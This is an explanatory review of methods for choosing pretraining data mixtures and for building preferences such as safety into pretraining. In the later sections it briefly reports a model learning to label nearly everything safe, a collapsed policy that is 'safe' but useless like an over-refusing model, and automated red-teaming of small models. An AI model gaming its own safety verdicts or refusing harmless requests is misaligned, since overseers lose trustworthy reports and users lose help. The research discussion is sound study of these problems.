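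Sampling a domain more often is only partly equivalent to giving its loss more weight. A domain can contribute 20% of the weighted loss by supplying 20% of the sequences, or by supplying 5% of them with each loss multiplied by four. The expected gradient is the same, but in the second case the model sees a quarter as many documents from that domain and the gradient estimate is noisier. In a test by Yuan and colleagues, sampling according to the weights gave a clearly lower validation loss than sampling uniformly and weighting the losses. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) reports that, with the sampled data held fixed, a suitable weight on the mathematics loss improved scores on both MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The results are compatible because the second study added loss weights to an existing mixture instead of using them to replace one.

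Small domains can also run out of data. If training uses $R$ tokens and domain $k$ has $N_k$ tokens and weight $w_k$, the model passes over that domain $w_kR/N_k$ times. In a run of 100 billion tokens, a 10% weight on a 1-billion-token domain means ten passes, and by then the model is partly memorising. In *Olmix*, the mixing framework used for Olmo 3, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which up to four passes did negligible harm. A cap of four passes would limit this domain's weight to 4%. They build such caps into the search for a mixture and find that the caps change the result considerably.

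The most important difference is that the goals may not be the domains. Nobody wants a low loss on web pages for its own sake. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes the choice of mixture as a problem on two levels:

$$\min_w F\big(\theta(w)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(w)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_k w_k L_k(\theta).$$

The inner level is ordinary training. The outer goal $F$ is whatever the developer cares about, usually a loss on held-out text. If $T_n$ is the loss on target $n$, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes it by about $-\eta\sum_k w_k\langle \nabla T_n, g_k\rangle$, where $w_k$ is the weight on domain $k$ and $g_k$ is that domain's gradient. The mixture can only average the domains' gradients, so if none of them has a positive inner product with $\nabla T_n$, no choice of weights will help target $n$.

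### DoReMi

DoReMi (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early method. It uses three stages to search for mixture weights that work across all domains, without specifying a downstream task.

First, a small reference model trains on a default mixture. Its loss on each domain indicates how predictable that text is for a model of its size. A proxy model of the same size then trains while an algorithm adjusts the domain weights. At each step the algorithm computes the excess loss $\lambda_k$, the average over domain $k$'s tokens of $\max\{\ell_{\text{proxy}}-\ell_{\text{ref}},\,0\}$, and updates

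$$w_k \leftarrow \frac{w_k e^{\lambda_k}}{\sum_j w_j e^{\lambda_j}},$$

plus a very small uniform share so that no weight reaches zero. With two equally weighted domains and excess losses of 0.5 and 0.1, the weights become 60% and 40%. This is a minimax method, because the weights keep moving towards the domain where the proxy lags most. Finally, the developers discard the proxy, average its weights over all steps, and train the full-size model on data sampled in those proportions.

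Subtracting the reference loss matters because some text, such as a list of random passwords, will always have a high loss, and plain minimax would concentrate on it. Xie and colleagues found that using the proxy's loss alone, or the reference's alone, gave lower downstream accuracy than using the difference between them.

DoReMi used two 280-million-parameter models to set the mixture of The Pile, a public dataset with 22 domains, for training an 8-billion-parameter model. The share of Pile-CC, a collection of general web text, rose from 11% to 61%, and the share of ArXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher than with The Pile's default weights. The model trained on the new mixture matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models added 8% to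 the compute.

Loss was lower than the default model's on all 22 domains, including those that now had far less data. No model could have beaten the default model on every domain if training had fully minimised the default weighted sum of losses, so training must have ended well short of that minimum. With a limited training budget, the mixture affects how fast a model learns as well as which trade-off it approaches. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text needs few examples, which leaves more room for text in between that also helps on other domains.

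The weights were not very stable. A 1-billion-parameter proxy produced weights that favoured a different web collection, OpenWebText, and improved the 8-billion model less than the 280-million proxy's weights had. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) compared two sets of DoReMi weights on the same model. One set improved perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) by 2.6% over The Pile's default weights, while the other, carried over from a different model, made almost no difference.

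Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of domains and found that no existing method, including DoReMi, consistently beat sampling every domain equally. In the worst case, perplexity was 6.9 points higher than with equal sampling. They attribute the failures to how each method estimates the effect of one domain on another. DoReMi's update treats a domain's loss as if only data from that domain could lower it, so it ignores any improvement on Wikipedia that might come from training on books. Their own method estimates these cross-effects during training and beat equal sampling on all six combinations, though by only 0.27 perplexity points on average.

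Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested DoReMi with 1-billion-parameter models and 17 of The Pile's domains. It averaged 47.9% on 13 tasks, against 45.8% for the human-chosen weights and 47.8% for training only on Pile-CC, which is general web text. Much of DoReMi's advantage over the human-chosen weights may therefore come from using more web text. *RegMix* (2024), which trains hundreds of tiny models on random mixtures and fits a regression to their losses, gave Pile-CC even more weight, at 87%.

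### GRAPE

DoReMi balances domains against each other, while *GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) balances target tasks, each represented by a small validation set held out from training. GRAPE keeps task weights $z_n$, which track how much emphasis each task needs, and domain weights $w_k$, which set the data mixture.

Its measure of progress is the proportional fall in a target's loss over one step. For a small step this is approximately the learning rate times

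$$\sum_k w_k\, \langle \nabla \log T_n,\; g_k\rangle.$$

Each inner product is a gradient alignment, which is positive if training on domain $k$ would help target $n$. The logarithm divides the gradient by the current loss, so a target does not get priority just because its loss is large.

Every 100 steps, GRAPE computes the alignment $a_n$ between each target and a batch from the current mixture, then multiplies the target's weight by $e^{-ca_n}$, where $c$ is a step size. This shifts weight toward targets that are improving slowly. GRAPE then computes the alignment $b_k$ between each domain and the weighted set of targets, and multiplies the domain's weight by $e^{cb_k}$. It rescales both sets of weights to sum to one and continues ordinary training with the new mixture.

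Take two invented targets, common sense and mathematics, with equal task weights, a mixture of 80% web text and 20% code, and $c=5$:

| Target | Alignment with web | Alignment with code | Progress at 80/20 | New task weight | Progress after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.30 | 35% | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 65% | 0.21 |

The model is behind on mathematics, so the task weight for mathematics rises. The domain scores are then about 0.21 for web text and 0.29 for code, which moves the mixture to 73% web and 27% code. With this mixture, the model improves faster on mathematics and a little more slowly on common sense.

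GRAPE uses gradients only to choose data and does not change the training step. This avoids most of the extra computation and memory that methods such as MGDA require. With seven domains and six targets, GRAPE needs about 15% more gradient computations than standard training, and about 25% more memory when the weights are updated.

Fan and colleagues compared GRAPE with uniform sampling and with DoGE, an earlier method that also uses gradient alignment but gives all targets equal weight. The targets were six multiple-choice tests of science, logic and common sense, and the data came in 20 topic clusters. A 125-million-parameter model trained on 1.6 billion tokens averaged 40.9% with uniform sampling, 42.5% with DoGE and 44.2% with GRAPE. Adding PCGrad to DoGE lowered its average to 41.9%.

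With 0.7 billion parameters and 7.8 billion tokens, the averages were 48.1%, 48.7% and 49.6%. DoGE scored highest on three of the six tests but fell below uniform sampling on the other three. GRAPE matched or beat uniform sampling on all six, though its lead on one was only 0.01 points. GRAPE scored lower than DoGE where DoGE did best, but its results were more even, as expected of a minimax method. It also matched the uniform baseline's average with about 40% fewer tokens.

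In another experiment, the training data covered six widely used languages and the targets were eight others, including Danish, Polish and Turkish. GRAPE reached a lower loss than uniform sampling and DoGE on all eight. Fan and colleagues then tried 12 more combinations of targets, some mixing code, mathematics and common sense, and GRAPE had a lower average loss than both baselines on every one.

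These models are small and their training was short. Fan and colleagues did not sweep GRAPE's settings, and their proof that it approaches the Pareto front assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have. GRAPE also gives more weight to the target that is improving most slowly, so a target that no domain can help will keep gaining weight while contributing nothing useful to the choice of data. Something similar may already happen at larger scale, since the task weights in the 0.7-billion-parameter model concentrated on a single difficult test late in training.

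### Changing the goals

GRAPE's targets act during the main training run, so a developer who changes them afterwards has to train again. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, avoid this by training one small "data expert" on each domain. For a proposed mixture, they predict each token's probability as the weighted average of the experts' probabilities:

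$$p_w(x_t\mid x_{<t}) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

If a web expert gives the correct next token a probability of 0.1 and a code expert gives it 0.5, a mixture of 75% web text and 25% code gives it 0.2, a loss of 1.61. Swapping the weights gives it 0.4, a loss of 0.92. Once the experts have scored a validation set, testing another mixture takes only this arithmetic. Testing a new goal requires running the same experts once over a different validation set, with no training.

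Separate experts don't capture how learning from one domain helps with another, so the raw predictions rank mixtures well but are inaccurate estimates of the actual losses. Belenki and colleagues therefore use the predictions as inputs to a regression fitted to 25 small models, seven of which are the experts. With a linear regression, this raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses from 0.65 to 0.95 for a goal that combined training domains with question-answering tasks.

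They then used the same 25 models to choose mixtures for three different goals and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each:

| Mixture chosen for | Perplexity on training domains | Perplexity on validation tasks | Accuracy on ten other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 8.04 | 22.89 | 35.2% |
| Validation tasks | 10.44 | 19.96 | 38.2% |
| Both | 9.26 | 20.59 | 38.3% |
| No goal (domains sampled by size) | 8.45 | 20.81 | 37.0% |

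The first three rows show a trade-off, and the choice of goal changed accuracy by three points. Optimising for the training domains gave the lowest accuracy of the four. In a separate check, accuracy on the ten tasks had a correlation of only 0.28 with average loss on the training domains, compared with 0.84 with loss on the validation tasks.

The "both" mixture was meant to minimise combined loss, but its loss, calculated from the logarithms of the perplexities, was $2.23+3.02=5.25$, compared with $2.13+3.04=5.17$ for sampling by size. The mixture chosen using small models was therefore not the best compromise for the larger one. DoReMi's published weights scored 36.4% in the same comparison, below sampling by size, but Belenki and colleagues took those weights from earlier work with a different set-up.

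Yuan and colleagues' method, ByDoRe, adjusts weights during a single proxy run, as DoReMi does, but aims to remove DoReMi's instability. DoReMi's weights swing widely because each batch gives a noisy estimate of each domain's loss. ByDoRe learns a probability distribution over mixtures. At each step, a small network takes the current domain losses as input and sets the distribution's parameters, and the proxy trains on a batch drawn with a sampled mixture. ByDoRe then updates the network to make mixtures that lower validation loss more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from a uniform distribution. The mean of the final distribution becomes the mixture for the full-size model.

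ByDoRe's weights settled quickly during training. Without the method's probabilistic part, they fluctuated, and nearly all the weight went to Pile-CC, the source of the validation data. The full method gave 59% of the weight to Pile-CC and 31% to Wikipedia. Its 1-billion-parameter model averaged 48.5% on the 13 tasks, compared with 48.2% for RegMix, 47.9% for DoReMi and 45.5% for data experts. In a harder test restricted to GitHub code and Enron emails, ByDoRe (38.4%) and DoReMi (38.2%) scored above the human-chosen weights, while RegMix and the data experts scored below them.

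| Method | Extra computation | Stability of the weights | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | Two small models, 8% of the 8B run | Large swings, averaged at the end | No explicit goal to change |
| GRAPE | About 15% more gradient computations in the main run | Penalties slow each change; one target can take over | Repeating the main run |
| Data experts | One small model per domain, or 25 with regression | No weights to track during training | Scoring new validation text |
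| ByDoRe | One proxy with 1 million parameters | Smooth in the published runs | Repeating the proxy run |

ByDoRe's search used $2.4\times10^{16}$ arithmetic operations, a quarter of the figure given for data experts and a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the final model. But the data-expert figure is for 17 models of 1 million parameters, each trained on about a billion tokens. Belenki and colleagues used 280-million-parameter models because 70-million-parameter ones ranked mixtures much less accurately when several goals counted, so the comparison is unfair on both compute and accuracy. At the recommended size, seven experts would take about a tenth as much compute as the 1-billion-parameter run they guided, and all 25 models would take about a third.

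Very small proxy models are generally questionable. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that models with 1 million parameters predicted the ranking of mixtures at 1 billion parameters with a correlation of 0.73, while those with 15 million or more exceeded 0.89. ByDoRe may need less accuracy because it does not fit a curve to many proxies, but it still assumes that mixture weights learned by a very small model suit one a thousand times larger. Its lead over RegMix was 0.28 points, so the saving in computation is much better established than the gain in quality.

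Data experts are the most convenient of the four for a developer who expects to revise the goals. They are less convenient when the data change, as often happens in real projects, because a new domain needs a new expert. Chen, Murray and colleagues simulated five rounds of adding, removing and splitting datasets, ending with 64 domains. They found that keeping the old proportions among unaffected domains and recomputing only the rest took 74% fewer proxy runs than starting over, and preserved 95% of the benefit.

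### The missing safety target

None of these studies includes a safety target, and Belenki and colleagues list safety among the criteria they did not investigate. GRAPE's targets were reasoning, code, mathematics and languages. The *Olmix* experiments averaged 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense question answering. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025), which searches for mixtures of topic clusters, optimised for three tests of science and common sense. Xie and colleagues suggest that minimax weighting could help groups of people who are neglected when results are averaged, but DoReMi applies it only to sources of text.

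Two studies come close to testing whether the pretraining mixture can serve several goals. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) had an explicit safety objective in pretraining and raised a safety score from 85.2 to 97.5, but by changing what the model learns to write, not the proportions of its data sources. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) compared training data with 0%, 15% and 100% safety examples, but in alignment training after pretraining.

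A safety target would be easy to add to most of these methods. The simplest is a harmlessness validation loss, the average per-token $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ of safe answers $y$ written for harmful requests $x$. Unlike a refusal rate, this loss can be used from the first training step. GRAPE could use it as another target, and data experts could estimate it without retraining.

A harmlessness loss computed on a set of safe answers would measure how probable the model finds those answers, which is different from how the model behaves. Suppose that during training the probability of a refusal rises from 1% to 2%, while the probability of a harmful answer rises from 10% to 40%. The harmlessness loss falls from 4.6 to 3.9, even though harmful answers have gone from ten to twenty times as likely as the refusal. The loss would also fall as the model became familiar with the wording of refusals,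 which it might learn from customer-service pages. Even for capabilities, loss can be a weak guide to performance. Across the models that Belenki and colleagues tested, the correlation between loss and accuracy on the same task was 0.90 for one set of science questions but 0.25 for a reading test.

A better target would compare two answers to each request and measure $\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harmful}}\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)$, which falls only when the safe answer becomes more likely relative to the harmful one. In the example above, it would rise from 2.3 to 3.0 and reveal the problem. Developers would need a second target to guard against over-refusal, using harmless requests that look dangerous, for which the model should prefer the helpful answer. Neither target would show whether the model's preference for safe answers lasts through later training. They also wouldn't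 show whether the model knows how to make a poison, which depends more on whether developers filter out text about making poisons.

Reweighting existing domains may do little to lower such a loss, because ordinary web text contains few careful answers to dangerous requests. Developers could add a domain of safe answers, but the limit on repetition would keep its share small. The safety set in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* has 5,457 examples. Assuming 300 tokens per example, four passes over the set would supply about 6.5 million tokens, or roughly one in every million of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining tokens. Even a 1% share of that mixture would require about ten thousand times as much safety text.

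## Can preferences be built into the pretraining objective?

Changing the data mixture changes how often a model trains on each kind of text, but the model still learns to imitate every passage. A more direct approach is to score each passage and use the score to adjust the loss. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares five ways of doing this.

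### Five alternatives to the standard loss

Korbak and colleagues split each document into segments, which are sentences in prose and single lines in code. An automatic scorer gives each segment $x^i$ a score $R(x^i)$, where higher is better. Let $\ell_i=-\log p_\theta(x^i\mid x^{<i})$ be the next-token loss on that segment. Standard pretraining minimises $\sum_i \ell_i$ over all documents and does not use the scores.

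Filtering, the bluntest alternative, discards every document whose average score is at or below a threshold $t$ and trains normally on the rest. The number of training tokens stayed fixed, so the filtered model trained on the remaining documents more than once.

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps all the text but gives worse segments less weight, minimising

$$\sum_i e^{R(x^i)/\beta}\,\ell_i .$$

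For toxicity, the score is minus the probability that a sentence is toxic, so it ranges from −1 to 0. That task used $\beta=1$, which gives a sentence that is certainly toxic a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 37% of a harmless sentence's weight. The model therefore still learns to write toxic sentences, but more slowly.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) compares each score $R$ with an expected score $V$, which an extra output of the network predicts from the text so far. The weight becomes $e^{(R-V)/\beta}$. After a string of insults, $V$ might be −0.6. With $\beta=1$, a polite next sentence then gets a weight of about 1.8 and another insult gets 0.67. The network learns to predict scores and tokens together, and a coefficient balances the two losses.

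Unlikelihood training pushes the model away from bad text. Segments above the threshold keep their ordinary loss, while each token $x^i_j$ of a bad segment contributes

$$-\alpha\log\big(1-p_\theta(x^i_j\mid \text{preceding text})\big).$$

This penalty is large when the model gives the token a high probability and close to zero when the probability is low. It applies to every token in a bad sentence, including the harmless ones, and gives no information about what to write instead.

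Conditional training puts a marker $c^i$ before each segment, "good" if the score is at least $t$ and "bad" otherwise. It then minimises the ordinary loss on the marked text:

$$-\log p_\theta(c^1,x^1,\ldots,c^n,x^n).$$

The model learns to write both kinds of text and to use the marker to tell which comes next. When the model is in use, developers start its output with the "good" marker and set the probability of the "bad" marker to zero. An ideal model would then write text with probability

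$$p(x\mid\text{good}) \propto p(x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x).$$

Suppose that 10% of the continuations of a passage are insulting, and that the scorer catches 95% of the insults and never flags a polite continuation. After the "good" marker, the share of insults falls to $0.005/0.905$, or about 0.6%, all of them insults the scorer missed. The formula has the same form as the optimum of RLHF, with the probability of a good label in place of $e^{r/\beta}$. Korbak's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats both methods as ways of conditioning a language model on evidence about human preferences.

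Filtering, RWR and AWR all produce weighted sums, like a data mixture, but they weight passages instead of sources. A passage that is both informative and rude has to get a single weight. Conditional training avoids that choice by adding a marker to the input, so the same text can have a different correct continuation depending on the marker. The two goals then compete only for the network's capacity.

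### Toxicity, personal data and code style

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens each. The models had three tasks, each with its own scorer. Detoxify, a toxic-comment classifier, scored how well they avoided offensive text, a personal-data detector scored how well they avoided details such as names and email addresses, and a style checker scored how well their Python followed PEP 8, the language's style guide. A sentence counted as bad if Detoxify rated it more than about 0.06% likely to be toxic, so the "bad" group probably included many ordinary sentences.

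To measure alignment, the team sampled 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and averaged the scorer's output. To measure capability, they estimated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\log\frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_n)}{p_\theta(x_n)},$$

where the $x_n$ are texts that GPT-3 wrote. A low value means that the small model gives these texts nearly as much probability as GPT-3 does. For code, the reference was a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's programming model. The measure favours standard training, because GPT-3 had standard training too, so it may overstate what the alternatives cost in capability.

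Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score about thirteenfold, from 0.0141 with standard pretraining to 0.0011. Both scores are small because most of what a model writes unprompted is harmless. Conditional training also stayed closer to GPT-3 on this task than the other four alternatives, and it was the only one of the five on the Pareto front in all three tasks. Filtering always ranked first or second on alignment, but it lost the most capability on personal data and on code. RWR and AWR barely improved alignment and still lost capability. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but poorly on the other tasks.

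Conditional training did well on most ordinary benchmarks. It did slightly better than standard training on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it came closest of the alternatives to the standard model. But on HumanEval, where models write short programs that must pass tests, all the alternatives did worse than standard training, except that filtering caught up when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training did no better there than filtering, RWR or AWR. One possible reason is that the code model saw a marker before almost every line in training but had to write its HumanEval answers with the markers blocked.

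Korbak and colleagues also red-teamed the models, searching for prompts that cause bad output. In each round, an OpenAI model wrote prompts, the team scored the responses, and the most damaging prompts served as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, average scores on toxicity and personal data were up to ten times lower for conditional training than for standard training. The most damaging toxicity prompt scored 0.96 against the standard model and 0.16 against the conditional one. The model trained with unlikelihood scored even lower, at 0.008, but did very badly on LAMBADA.

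For personal data, however, the worst prompt found for the conditional model was more damaging than the worst found for the standard model. It was a list of email addresses and scored 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the standard model's. A "good" marker at the start may have little effect when the prompt itself is full of personal data. Scores were still rising after ten rounds for every method, so the search had not reached the limit of what an attacker could do.

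*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used documents' web addresses as labels instead of judgements of harm. Starting the output with Wikipedia's address made a model trained with these labels less toxic, as measured by Detoxify. It also reduced toxicity in a model trained without them, but by less. Some of the benefit of a label may therefore come from prompting for a type of text that the model already associates with good behaviour.

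### Feedback throughout training or near the end

Korbak and colleagues tested whether feedback near the end of training would do as well. They took standard models trained on 50% or 90% of the data and used each of the five alternative losses to train them on the rest. The documents and their order were the same as for the conditionally pretrained model.

No model that received feedback only late in training matched the conditionally pretrained model's alignment score on any of the tasks. On personal data, where lower scores are better, the conditionally pretrained model scored 0.0013. The best score among the other models was 0.0018 when feedback covered the last half of training and 0.0023 when it covered the last tenth. Red-teaming took ten rounds to raise the conditionally pretrained model's personal-data score to the level a fine-tuned model reached after one.

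This is good evidence that more feedback helps but weaker evidence that early feedback helps, because the conditionally pretrained model had labels on all 3.32 billion tokens, ten times as many as the model fine-tuned on the last tenth. Separating the two effects requires experiments that vary only when feedback starts. The fine-tuned models also had to learn what the new markers meant, and their alignment and capability were noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the shorter run.

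The comparison was also generous to fine-tuning, allowing it 10% and 50% of the pretraining budget, well above the 0.1% to 1.6% that Korbak and colleagues cite. However, they left out reinforcement learning because their own attempts at it were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore does not show how pretraining with feedback compares with a well-tuned RLHF pipeline. Korbak's thesis cautiously concludes that using feedback from the start "tends to be more effective" than using it only in supervised fine-tuning.

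Scoring the data takes extra compute. Korbak and colleagues expect the amount to be small because the scorer can be much smaller than the language model. In their toxicity runs, the classifier had the same 124 million parameters as the model, so scoring took perhaps a third as much compute as training. For a model a hundred times larger, the same classifier would add almost nothing to the compute used for training. They also point to PaLM 2, a Google model whose developers got good results on toxicity by adding markers to only a fraction of the data.

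### Training against a judge

Conditional training still uses the text as people wrote it. *Self-Improving Pretraining* (Tan, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2026) goes further by replacing parts of the text and rewarding the model for its own writing. The Meta team published the method in January 2026 and has since expanded the paper under the title *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*.

The method cuts pretraining text into 128-token pieces. At each step, the current piece is the suffix and the text before it is the prefix. The policy, the 1.4-billion-parameter model being trained, writes its own continuations of the prefix, called rollouts. A rewriter, a separate model that has already been post-trained, can supply an improved version of the original suffix. A judge then scores the candidates.

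Online DPO uses the best candidate as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one. Reward-filtered training is simpler and applies the ordinary next-token loss to the best candidate. Early in training, the judge mostly picks original or rewritten suffixes because the rollouts are poor, and it picks more rollouts as the policy improves.

The prefix stays unchanged even when it is unsafe, so the policy learns to continue unsafe conversations safely. It could not learn this from a corpus with all such conversations removed. For the safety experiments, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model, as the rewriter. Without this fine-tuning, the model refused to rewrite unsafe text. The rewriter received a reward of 1 for copying a safe suffix exactly and 0 for anything else. For an unsafe suffix, the reward was the average of the rewrite's quality and safety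 scores.

The safety judge came from the same Llama model. Before training, its accuracy at choosing the better of two continuations was close to chance, partly because it favoured text that looked complete. Training raised its reward above 90% on both quality and safety. For the quality and factuality experiments, the main judge was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, which needed only a prompt and no further training.

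The safety score is the average of five yes-or-no judgements of a single text. The quality score is the share of comparisons a candidate wins when every pair of candidates is compared. These two scores are added with equal weight. The factuality score is 1 if a text has no false statements, 0.5 if it may have some and 0 if it definitely does, and it is added to the quality score in the same way. The factuality judge treats the original suffix as accurate, so errors on web pages can affect the reward.

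An invented example shows how much depends on the weights:

| Candidate | Quality | Safety | Sum | Sum with safety counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suffix | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Rollout A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Rollout B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Rollout A is the preferred text in online DPO under both weightings. With equal weights, the rejected text is rollout B, which is clumsy but safe, so the policy gets no signal against the unsafe original. Counting safety twice makes the original the rejected text instead.

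### Continued pretraining

Most of the experiments take a Llama model that has finished ordinary pretraining and train it for another 2,000 steps, with 16 rollouts per prefix. The safety experiments use RedPajama, a web corpus filtered here to include unsafe material, while the quality and factuality experiments use SlimPajama, a cleaner derivative of RedPajama.

| Training | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes | Standard tests | Factuality | Safety |
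|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 47.6 | 42.3 | 76.9 |
| Next-token, SlimPajama | 49.0 | 44.9 | 46.8 | 44.0 | 77.0 |
| Next-token, RedPajama | 54.5 | 52.6 | 47.9 | – | 75.5 |
| Self-improving, for quality | 86.3 | – | 50.8 | – | – |
| Self-improving, for factuality | 84.0 | – | 50.5 | 57.6 | – |
| Self-improving, for safety | 73.6 | 77.7 | 49.1 | – | 91.1 |

Quality here means the percentage of comparisons won against the original Llama model. Each self-improving run raised its target score without lowering the average score on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Neither safety training nor factuality training optimised the other objective, so a developer who wants both needs to include both in the reward.

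The safety average covers five sets of prompts, and the gain varied among them. On web text with unsafe prefixes, the share of safe continuations rose from 68.0% to 95.2%. On the harmful requests in XSTest, a test of exaggerated refusal, it rose only from 39.5% to 52.5%, so the model still responded unsafely to nearly half of them. That unsafe response rate is the measure closest to an attack success rate.

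XSTest also contains harmless requests that look dangerous, included to detect over-refusal. Tan and colleagues scored the answers to these only for safety. A refusal would count as safe, so the rise from 85.2% to 92.8% on this set does not show whether the model became less willing to help.

In one test, ordinary training on a single rollout, with no judge to select it, made the policy collapse into meaningless strings of words and symbols. It lost 98% of the quality comparisons on ordinary prefixes but scored 99.5 on safety. Like a model that refuses everything, the policy was safe but not useful, which shows why the reward needs a quality term.

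Other tests show which parts of the method matter. Training directly on rewritten suffixes, without a judge, raised safety to about 85 but barely changed quality. Online DPO with a judge choosing between a rewrite and one rollout won 60.0% of the quality comparisons on ordinary prefixes and 87.2% on unsafe ones. The run with the 91.1 safety score used no rewrites, only the original suffix and 16 rollouts as candidates. It won more comparisons on ordinary prefixes (73.6%) but fewer on unsafe ones (77.7%). The rewriter may therefore be most useful for teaching the policy to recover from unsafe prefixes.

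More rollouts generally helped. On held-out SlimPajama text, factuality was 37.8 with two rollouts, 43.6 with four, 60.0 with eight and 63.5 with sixteen. But the number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. Seventeen candidates make 136 pairs, so the safety run required about 70 million comparisons for about 66 million tokens of suffix text. The judge also writes out its reasoning before each verdict, which adds to the compute. Comparing every candidate with a single reference text takes less compute, but in a run with eight rollouts it lowered the quality win rate from 84.3% to 72.1%.

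Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower than next-token training, but argue that it will be worthwhile when developers have more compute than good text. Their baselines were trained on similar data with much less compute, so the results don't show whether training a larger standard model would be a better use of the same compute.

### Training from scratch

Training from random weights is a better test of whether preferences can shape pretraining itself. Tan and colleagues did this only for safety, with 21,000 steps on RedPajama and one rollout per prefix. These runs used reward-filtered training instead of online DPO.

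| Training from scratch | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard next-token loss | 1.3 | 2.4 | 85.2 |
| Next-token loss on rewrites | 1.6 | 2.4 | 96.7 |
| Judge chooses original or rewrite | 5.3 | 25.8 | 96.4 |
| Judge chooses rollout or rewrite | 32.4 | 12.1 | 97.5 |

Rewriting alone accounts for 11.5 points of the full method's 12.3-point gain in safety. The judge mainly improved quality. Letting it choose between rollouts and rewrites gave the best quality on ordinary prefixes, while letting it choose between originals and rewrites gave better quality on unsafe ones.

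All four models are weak. Even the best lost about two-thirds of its comparisons with the original Llama model, which had far more pretraining. The standard model trained from scratch scored 85.2 on safety, against 76.9 for Llama, probably because incoherent text is seldom harmful. Some of a from-scratch model's safety may disappear as it learns to write well, so gains at this scale are a poor guide to how a fully trained model would behave.

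### Scorers that are also examiners

Korbak and colleagues measured alignment with the same programs they used to label the training data. This is reasonable for code style, where the checker nearly defines the goal. It is more doubtful for toxicity, because a model can learn to avoid text that Detoxify flags and still produce text that people find offensive. The red-teaming used the same scorers, so it would not have exposed that failure.

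Detoxify also defines harm narrowly, as rude or disrespectful comments that might drive someone out of a discussion, so polite instructions for making a poison would pass. The thirteenfold reduction in toxicity is therefore evidence of less rudeness, and doesn't directly measure dangerous assistance. The safety judge in Tan and colleagues' work is broader, since it is simply prompted to assess whether a text is safe, but what counts as "safe" then depends on the judge's own training.

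The Meta safety results are partly protected against this circularity because the fine-tuned Llama judge guided training and GPT-OSS-120B did the evaluation, though both used the same prompt. For quality and factuality, GPT-OSS-120B both guided training and did the evaluation. The factuality score on held-out web text, which it assigned using the same prompt as in training, rose from 36.6 to 63.5. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, the two scores rose from 22.4 to 27.7 and from 35.9 to 42.5. The improvement is real by both measures, but much smaller on the test that doesn't rely on the training judge.

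The method builds preferences into pretraining only in a limited sense, because the judge's standards come from its own post-training. A team needs a good post-trained model to begin, and that model's blind spots carry over into the next model's pretraining. Tan and colleagues argue that the gains do not come only from the reward model's size, because their 1.4-billion-parameter policy beat the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on safety and quality. But that base version lacks the post-training that the judge had, so the comparison does not rule out a transfer of preferences from the judge.

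In the expanded paper, the policy learns to do some of the judging itself. After each continuation, it writes a short assessment and a verdict of safe or unsafe. The loss is a weighted sum,

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \omega L_{\text{verdict}},$$

where the second term is the ordinary loss on an assessment written by the external judge. The team had to balance safe and unsafe examples carefully. Without this, as the policy became safer, it learned to call nearly everything safe.

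The extra task raised the average safety score from 91.1 to 94.6, with almost no change on standard tests. Sampling eight continuations and keeping the one that the policy rated safest raised it to 98.2. On the harmful XSTest requests, a policy trained with eight rollouts gave a safe response 66.1% of the time on average, and 87.5% after selection. Most of the gain on the hardest requests therefore came from choosing among answers, which required eight answers and 64 verdicts per request. The policy still learns to give these verdicts by imitating the external judge.

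### Adjustable and fixed trade-offs

Korbak and colleagues' main results form a Pareto front across methods, using the best configuration of each. They also varied the threshold for conditional training and filtering, which shows the trade-off within each of these two methods. Each new threshold requires another pretraining run.

Once trained, a conditional model offers only two settings, "good" and "bad". More markers could provide finer control, and labels for harmful web pages use the same principle on a larger scale. Because the model has learned to write bad text, anyone who controls the markers can request it. This is useful for training a toxicity detector but dangerous if the model is openly released.

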